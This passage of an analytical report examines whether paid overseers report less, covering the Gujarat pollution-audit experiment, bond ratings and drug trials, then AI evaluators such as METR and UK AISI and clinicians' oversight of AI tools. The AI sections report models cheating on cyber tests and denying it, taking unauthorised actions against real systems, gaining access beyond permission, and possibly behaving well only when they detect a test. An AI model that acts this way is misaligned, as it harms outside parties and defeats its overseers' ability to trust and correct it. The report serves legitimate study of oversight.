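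There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year. The pollution levels they reported had fallen throughout the first year, but then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise it, so anything else that changed for this group at the same time could have contributed. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also improved accuracy by themselves. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately after one of their other plants had received a surprise back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

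The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Nine of the 42 audit firms active in the first year worked under both systems at once, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. Comparing reports with back-checks within each firm gives a result in the same direction, but it is based on fewer readings and could be due to chance.

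The higher fee makes it harder to attribute the result to the conflict of interest alone. Under the old system, auditors had a reason to please the plant and also lacked the money to do the work, so even an underpaid auditor with no tie to the plant might have skipped readings. The new fee brought in about 21,000 rupees more per audit, while the researchers estimate that taking all the readings added about 26,000 rupees in costs. Honest auditors therefore did not profit from the change, but many could not have done the job without the extra money.

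The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that almost any independent audit would have looked good by comparison. This is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, which would probably be smaller in a market that already worked better. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. In the same post, the blogger credits the experiment with giving reformers the evidence they needed to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

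The Gujarat results also help show whether overseers deceive themselves or others. The laboratory experiments with accountants used cases that reasonable people could judge either way. A pollution reading leaves much less room for judgement, and an auditor who reports a reading that nobody took knows it is false. Most of the inaccurate reports in Gujarat therefore probably came from a lack of effort or honesty, which may be why changing the auditors' incentives corrected so many of them.

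### What the regulator did afterwards

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's approval and took effect only in January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* (2015) announced that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can choose, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

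Officials did not adopt the on-site back-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders, they were still reading the audit reports themselves in 2019 instead of paying academics to repeat the measurements. No official explained why, though 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have contributed. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them, and neither had an existing system of third-party auditors to reform.

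The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national audit office, later examined 26 of the audit reports, covering 2017 to 2019. Its *Other important issues* (2022) describes mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitoring equipment. Only six of the reports calculated a plant's total air pollution emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The regulator did not raise the missing figures with the auditors. The office concluded that these gaps and the lack of public access to the reports defeated the scheme's "very purpose".

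This is discouraging, but it does not show that auditors had gone back to inventing readings. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honest measurements can differ. The state government also replied that its legal limits applied to concentrations, not total amounts. Nobody has published a repeat of the original comparison between auditors and back-checks. It is therefore unknown how much of the 80% improvement lasted after the regulator kept random assignment but dropped the part of the package that could reveal a false reading.

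Random assignment has since become national policy. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules that require it and bar auditors from having financial or family ties to the projects they check. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list, among an auditor's tasks, audits carried out "upon assignment by the project proponent", which seems to conflict with random assignment. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the environment minister was presenting third-party audits as a way to stop illegal mining.

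### Car inspections, factory audits and bond ratings

In much of the United States, drivers take their cars to a private garage of their choice for a compulsory emissions test, and can go elsewhere next time. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

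Competition normally improves a service, but here customers want a pass rather than the accurate test the public wants. The researchers did not assign competitors at random, so garages with more competitors nearby might also have tested different kinds of cars. Still, garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which fits the explanation that they were lenient to keep business. If the same holds for other kinds of oversight, adding overseers to a market could weaken checks as long as the party being examined chooses its overseer.

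Large brands use factory audits to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as working conditions, and either the brand or the supplier may pay for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when members of the audit team had been to the supplier before, when the team had less training or experience, and when it was all male.

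The study has no back-checks like Gujarat's, so it counts only the violations that auditors reported, not those they missed. A supplier that pays for its own audit might really have fewer violations, for instance because it has cleaned up to win new customers. The other findings make it less likely that differences between factories explain everything, since the audit team's training and make-up should not change what is wrong with a factory. They also show that who pays is only one influence on how strict an audit is.

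Rating agencies grade how likely bond issuers are to fail to repay, so their ratings can later be checked against which issuers did fail. The two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), once charged the investors who used their ratings, then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Between those years, an issuer could pay Moody's to rate a bond while investors paid S&P for its rating of the same bond.

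Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase looks like leniency towards paying clients, because it occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, namely those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

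Higher ratings are not necessarily worse. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall attributes this to the private information an agency can get through its contract with the issuer. The higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found could therefore reflect better knowledge. Their result for weaker bonds does not rule this out, because an issuer's private information may also be most useful for those bonds.

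Other research on rating agencies gives more support to the idea of bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same firm, so differences between agencies cannot explain the result. Paying the overseer may thus bring in better information but also bias how the overseer uses it, and which effect is larger could vary between markets.

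### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

Medicine has the most research on who pays for a test. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reported that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The review rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. Only four papers compared harmful side effects, and their combined result was compatible with a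 large difference in either direction.

Sponsored studies may report more favorable results for reasons other than bias. A company sees the early results for its own products and can drop the weak ones before it pays for a large trial, so the products it tests may really be better. It may also be able to afford larger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. The sponsored studies were no worse than others on most standard measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment).

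Sponsors can also influence a result before anyone collects data. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists the framing of the question and the design of the study among the possible routes. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, and the result would mislead even if every later step were flawless. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive", which is stronger than the review's own quality ratings justify.

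In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the data less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Better products can't easily explain this, because a better drug would improve both the data and the conclusion. The gap suggests that the data were interpreted favourably. The review as a whole makes some bias likely, but the figure of 1.27 probably combines bias with real differences between products.

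### What carries over to AI evaluation

Duflo and colleagues believe that the core problem exists in every market for third-party audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. AI companies also choose and pay their own evaluators. Gujarat's experience suggests that certificates, limits on repeat work for the same client and penalties on paper will not keep oversight reliable if the overseer's income depends on satisfying the client and nobody rechecks the results.

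The two-thirds miss rate does not apply directly to AI evaluation, because it came from a market in which auditors often earned too little to take the readings and the regulator gave their reports little attention. An AI evaluator may have more reason to protect its reputation. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation restrains auditors better in markets with few firms, but they add that recent American history shows it is not reliable enough without regulatory oversight.

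Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI companies. Dozens of certified firms could audit a Gujarat textile plant, and a new auditor could do it in a few days, whereas an evaluator may need weeks to learn an AI company's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. Gujarat's plants also had to accept the auditor they were given, because a court had ordered the audits and the regulator could shut a plant that did not file one. If no court or regulator had similar power over an AI company, it could turn away any evaluator it had not chosen.

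The largest difference is in what a second party can remeasure. Some AI tests are as repeatable as a pollution reading. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model refused 480 of 500 requests for help making a toxic chemical. If the company keeps that exact version of the model, another team can send the same 500 requests with the same settings. The answers may vary slightly between runs, but an invented score would probably stand out. Another team could back-check a random 20% of such tests at modest cost.

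Much of what matters about a new model is harder to check than soot emissions. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 tasks. A team that runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. If a second team reports sabotage and the first did not, the first team most likely missed it by chance, so a regulator could not treat the difference as evidence of a false report. Results also depend on how skilfully a team draws out a model's abilities, and many dangers have no agreed limit like the 150 milligrams for soot. Some estimates, such as whether a model could disable a power grid, can't be checked safely by letting the model try.

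A repeated test can also reproduce the first test's mistake. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of audit visits in advance and could run their filters on those days, which is one reason for making back-checks unannounced. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass both the original evaluation and an honest repeat of it. A back-check of the tests performed would also find nothing wrong if the company's contract had left a danger out of the evaluation, much as a drug company may leave out a comparison that could make its drug look bad.

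Back-checks could therefore show whether an AI evaluator truthfully reported the tests it ran, but they would show much less about how well it searched for faults. Planting faults could measure that, but only for the kinds of fault people thought to plant.

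## Do AI evaluators that depend on AI companies report less?

AI companies run most of the evaluations they cite publicly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with their models. It links each evaluation to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Companies did 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 by other organisations, or roughly two per system card.

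The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of charitable, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

The researchers could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Companies also choose which evaluations to cite, so an outside test that went badly might never appear in a system card. And a simple count weights a short quiz the same as a month-long investigation. The 68% figure therefore shows who runs the tests that companies publish, but not whether internal testers miss more faults than outsiders do.

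*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 release reports by developers with 248 third-party sources on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including environmental impact, it was declining. Developers may be avoiding tests that could embarrass them, or skipping them because no customer or law requires them. The paper compares coverage and does not measure how often evaluators miss problems.

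The market for outside evaluation is small on both sides. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, alongside a small number of government bodies, and only a few developers take part, all voluntarily. An evaluator that falls out with one developer could lose a large part of its work.

### Fees, free computing, donations and access

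Some evaluators disclose who pays them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes a list of its clients. The list includes OpenAI, for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It also includes OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, for an evaluation of one of Google DeepMind's systems on the same problems. Readers can take these relationships into account, although the list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

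A company can also sell other products or services to the developers it evaluates. Scale AI sold training data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and ranked their models on its own leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a critique, argues that such a company has a reason to design tests that suit its customers.

The critique also includes a small simulation of what could go wrong even if everyone acted in good faith. Two AI models of similar ability, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the experts at two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two new models' responses to 805 queries. GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose the GPT-4o-trained model 39% of the time. No money was involved, so the difference must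 come from the judges' preferences, and separating a company's sales staff from its evaluators would not remove it. However, the simulation measured preferences between answers and did not count missed faults.

Evaluators also depend on AI companies in a less obvious way, through free use of their models. METR uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Without them, it would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

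METR's donors include foundations, pooled charitable funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. METR bans donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but the ban does not mention outside investors. A donor who holds shares in an AI company would gain from a lenient report, but has much less control over the report than a client who sets the terms of the work and decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

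The need to keep access can influence even an evaluator that has secure funding and no wish to please anyone. Suppose an evaluator expects to assess a company's models 20 more times, and each assessment is worth one unit of public benefit. It has a minor but embarrassing finding worth half a unit, and it believes that publishing it would raise the chance of losing all future access by 5 percentage points. Publishing would then lose one unit of future benefit on average (0.05 × 20), twice what the finding is worth, so an evaluator that cared only about the public might leave it out. At the same risk, publishing a finding worth ten units would do the public far more good than harm.

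On this reasoning, evaluators who depend on access should withhold small criticisms long before large ones, and those who believe in their work should be affected at least as much as cynical ones. Evaluators are most likely to go wrong in estimating how much a finding matters. The experiments with auditors suggest that people in a close relationship with a client unknowingly judge ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. Several findings that each look minor may also add up to a serious problem.

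### METR's account of its own constraints

The most direct evidence comes from METR's description of how it produced its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

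METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The public report names four participants, but companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will look better than the industry as a whole.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR says that, apart from the exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important, which a close relationship with the companies could bias.

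METR also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This may have helped persuade competitors to take part in the same exercise. But a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards, and that company faces less pressure to improve without a comparison.

METR judged the unflattering claims it left out to be weak and barely relevant. Most careful writers would cut such claims from any report. The omissions would be biased if METR held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and METR does not say in its account whether it also cut weakly supported praise. An outside reviewer could check by reading the omitted claims of both kinds, without publishing them.

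METR's account is more credible because METR had little to gain from volunteering it. The account shows that the relationship with the companies shaped the process and some of the wording. It does not show that METR held back a serious fault, and it gives no count of the omissions. METR says it dropped small criticisms and kept its main conclusions, which is what the calculation about access would lead us to expect. But METR would also report this pattern if it had misjudged the importance of what it dropped.

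### Criticism that dependent evaluators have published

In May 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

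METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers who see only the final versions would not know that a company had fixed problems in its report after seeing a critic's draft. METR also criticised Anthropic in the review despite depending on it for access to non-public material.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. By the time of the review, METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. Although METR did not make the finding that would have hurt Anthropic most, its reasons do not depend on Anthropic's argument, and an evaluator trying to please the company could simply have accepted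 its survey.

The British government funds UK AISI, so the institute does not need AI companies' money, but it does need their cooperation to test models before release. It has still published unwelcome results about several of them. In July, Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that all five frontier models the institute examined cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model, which the institute had tested before its public release, engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than two of its predecessors.

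Outside scrutiny can also expose faults before the evaluator has written anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests, and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

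Anthropic's first search had therefore missed one of the four incidents now known. The company attributes this to its use of an automated search, which suited the volume of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. METR did not find the missed incident, and Anthropic might have found it later anyway. But METR's review prompted Anthropic to catch something its own check had overlooked, even though METR depended on Anthropic for access.

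These examples show that dependent evaluators sometimes criticise AI companies, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such evaluators withhold criticism. Suppose an evaluator publishes six critical findings in a year. Outsiders can't tell whether it found only those six problems or found 20 and withheld 14, or whether it missed another 30.

### Two accounts of one testing incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing several models' cyberattack abilities when some of them, most often Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, and on 23 October it and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. The two analyses allow a rare comparison of how a developer and an outside evaluator report the same events.

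Anthropic and UK AISI both had something to lose, because Anthropic had built the model and the institute had designed the test. In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI acknowledged that it had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute also reported mistakes in its own instructions, some of which put the network needed for the intended solution off limits.

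The institute's August report counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave the figure for Mythos 5 alone, which was 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, compared with 8% across all the models, so Anthropic did not use the average to make its own model look better. But it also pointed out, correctly, that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. Both facts make the incident look less like ordinary use.

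Anthropic examined all nine runs, while the institute concentrated on the most serious one but tested more widely around it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run in simulation with different information, then put eight recent models through 100 new simulated scenarios. They found that Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to justify continuing. It also continued in situations where, when asked separately, it said that continuing would harm real people. Several other models, including some of OpenAI's, showed the same inconsistency. Testing competitors' models gave readers a comparison that the nine Mythos 5 runs alone could not provide.

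XenoSpectrum's comparison of the accounts found that both organisations considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared and saw much less of this behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the drop, while the institute said it could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues had some evidence for this from Anthropic's more recent models, which reasoned more often that someone might be testing their alignment. Models that reasoned this way generally did not attack.

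Anthropic's explanation is more flattering to Anthropic, as we would expect if a conflict of interest had influenced it. But one disagreement is weak evidence of bias. The two organisations used different methods, Anthropic stated its view cautiously, and both explanations could be partly right. The institute had its own interest too, because a debate about the model's training draws attention away from how the institute set up the test. The institute addresses this in its report by stating that better containment is essential however well aligned the model is.

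The accounts are also less separate than they look. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the full report says that the two groups worked closely together, sharing and discussing their findings. They agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. The institute's researchers therefore had the full record and based all their results on it. But because the groups discussed their findings, one may have persuaded the other, so agreement between their accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never spoken.

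UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review. METR is better placed to review them than the organizations that built the model and ran the test. But it lists UK AISI among its donors and uses free tokens from Anthropic. In such a small field, it may be hard to find a qualified reviewer with no tie to either organization.

In September, weeks after the August disclosure, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. There is no evidence that this was punishment for publishing bad news, though an evaluator could easily read it that way. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident as part of a wider security review. A British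 government spokesperson said that the institute was still working closely with the company, and Järviniemi and colleagues later tested Mythos 5.1 with access to its full reasoning. Still, other evaluators will have noticed that Anthropic could decide alone whether a government body saw its model before the public did.

### Shared funders and former colleagues

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman traced the money and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that create or support organisations describing themselves as independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three groups. One member's chief executive, for example, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and had run an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

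Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators relied on a charity funded by oil investors. Bak-Coleman objects to the structure and does not accuse individual evaluators of dishonesty. The objection uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of a potential conflict.

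Many outsiders probably would, but the test measures trust, and an evaluator can lose the public's trust without missing any faults. Bak-Coleman's map shows many connections that could allow influence, but it doesn't show whether any evaluator has changed a finding because of them. Bak-Coleman compiled the map with extensive help from AI and invites readers to report mistakes.

The comparison with oil or drug companies is also limited. A drug company that sponsors a trial can choose the question and the competing treatment, whereas a donor to a charity that supports an evaluator usually has no such control. A donor who owns AI shares may also prefer reassuring results, while one who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming ones. The same donor may both own shares and fear a catastrophe, so the existence of a tie does not show in which direction the evaluator is likely to err.

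Evaluators' shared backgrounds could cause a different problem. If most evaluators trained in the same places and worry about the same dangers, there may be other dangers that none of them test for. A second evaluator from the same community would then add little.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One example is METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to a safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation had ended.

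AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. Someone who has trained frontier models is more likely to know how they fail and to recognise when a company's explanation makes no sense. Excluding everyone with such experience could raise the miss rate more than removing the conflicts would lower it. These are reasons to hire from AI companies, but not to let evaluators assess a company while negotiating for a job there, or to rely on so few funders.

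### Company staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators need employees who know where the problems are and feel free to discuss them. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 raised doubts about whether employees can speak freely. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its report in late August. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

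The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, reject OpenAI's account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He also said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In an open letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

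Of the three OpenAI dismissals in these reports, only Korbak's involves METR, and the reason for it comes from his own account. OpenAI has not said publicly what he disclosed or which rule he broke. A company that invites evaluators in can have good reasons to restrict some details, such as weaknesses in its security, but it can also use such restrictions to keep embarrassing facts from them. The public evidence doesn't show which happened here.

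In an earlier case, OpenAI and an employee also disagreed about what counted as sensitive. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported on Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company dismissed in 2024. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive information, and that this was normal at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, but by his account, a memo about security was a major reason for his dismissal.

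The 2026 dismissals became public after METR had published its findings, so they could affect only later investigations. The three researchers fear that OpenAI's statements have discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less. The evaluator may then never learn which logs to request, and its report will contain no redaction to show readers that something is missing. Nobody has measured whether this has happened.

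### The missing comparison

No published study has given dependent and independent AI evaluators the same known faults and compared how many each group missed. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the effects of independence are hard to study because a researcher needs to know what would have happened under a different arrangement, and experimental data is not always available. They simulated the AI market instead, but they varied the secrecy of test questions, not the independence of evaluators, so their results do not show whether dependent evaluators miss more faults.

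A suitable comparison group is also hard to find, because almost everyone who can examine a frontier model closely does so with its developer's permission. To separate the effect of dependence from the effect of access, some evaluators would need the same access under a binding contract or a law that prevents the developer from revoking it.

Researchers could make a rougher comparison using past cases. They could list faults that came to light after a model's release, identify the evaluators who had tested that model, and check whether each had tested for the fault, noticed it and reported it. The evaluators' private notes and the companies' redaction requests would show whether an evaluator missed a fault, left it out of the report or was asked to remove it. This method would leave out faults that nobody has found yet. It would also require companies to let evaluators share their files with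 the researchers, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could repeat the auditors' readings without the auditors' permission.

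## Do clinicians check AI less strictly when they profit from it?

Clinicians oversee AI at two points. Doctors often advise their hospital or practice on whether a tool is good enough to adopt. Once it is in use, a clinician checks its output for each patient. Someone who profits from the tool could be too lenient at either point.

American medicine has better records of who pays whom than AI evaluation does, because drug and device companies must report most of their payments to doctors. But the records don't show how carefully those doctors check anything. No published study appears to have varied clinicians' financial stake in an AI tool while keeping the tool and the workload the same, so researchers can only infer how a financial stake affects checking.

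Automation bias and workload could also explain many of the same facts. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can affect people who gain nothing from the machine. A doctor with 25 notes to sign at the end of a clinic may skim them all, no matter who benefits.

### Payments from the makers of AI devices

Makers of AI medical devices paid $59.3 million to 46,315 American clinicians between 2017 and 2023, according to *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025). The researchers matched the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised AI devices to firms and products in Open Payments, the federal register of industry payments. For companies that also sell other devices, they counted only payments linked to an AI product. Only 95 of the 390 firms on the FDA list appeared in the matched data, and the researchers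 think most of the others paid clinicians nothing. When they checked a random tenth of the devices, they found that their method had captured 89% of the payment value, so the total is probably a little low. It also excludes about $60 million for research, much of which goes to institutions.

Payments averaged about $1,280 per clinician over seven years. Nearly all recipients got food and drink, and in most specialties the typical single payment was under $70. Annual payments rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, which was still only about 1% of what device companies paid clinicians.

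The payments were concentrated in a few fields. About 75% of cardiac electrophysiologists, who treat heart rhythm problems, received at least one, compared with 7.6% of diagnostic radiologists and 2.1% of general surgeons. One company, Biosense Webster, paid 82.5% of the money in electrophysiology. A hospital seeking advice on an AI device from an electrophysiologist without such payments could have chosen from only about a quarter of the specialty.

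Bergman and colleagues measured payments but had no data on which devices the clinicians used or how closely they supervised them. Teaching hospitals were 34% more likely than other hospitals to have a doctor who received a payment. These hospitals are among the best equipped to test a new tool, so companies may be paying for expertise, buying goodwill, or both.

Research on other devices links company payments to doctors with the products those doctors choose. Annapureddy and colleagues (2020) studied 145,900 American patients who received an implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. Patients were more likely to get one from the manufacturer that had paid their doctor the most than from any other single manufacturer. The payments may have influenced the doctors, but companies also have reason to pay doctors who already like their products, for example to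 train other doctors. A doctor who chooses a device because of a payment might also still monitor it carefully afterward.

The register has a gap in its coverage of the fastest-spreading AI tools. The FDA has not regulated many popular tools, including software that writes doctors' notes, and Bergman and colleagues say that reporting duties are unclear for companies whose software does not count as a medical device.

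### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

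Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals across the United States were already using, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 17% of those without it. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The same year, STAT News reported that Epic had given some hospitals financial incentives, worth as much as $1 million, to use its algorithms. Such a payment creates a conflict of interest when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt the model, because it may lose money if it tests the model and rejects it. Hospitals also had more ordinary reasons for not testing, since the model came from a supplier they already relied on, and a proper test takes thousands of patient records and staff who can analyse them. Nobody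 has compared how often hospitals with and without the incentives tested the model or switched it off.

The payments went to institutions, so a nurse who ignored a sepsis alert, or followed a bad one, had no obvious financial reason to do so. The model gave about seven false alerts for every correct one, so staff were more likely to start distrusting it than to trust it too much.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures describe an older version. They still show how far a vendor's figures can differ from those of an outside test, and that a weak tool can reach many hospitals before anyone publishes such a test.

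### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first system in 1998. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, soon began to pay extra for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

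The large studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography did not show that it improved accuracy. One study followed 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study (Fenton et al., 2007). At those seven, the false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by about a fifth, with no clear gain in cancers found. Another compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it (Lehman et al., 2015). Radiologists missed 14.7% of cancers with CAD and 12.7% without. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used CAD.

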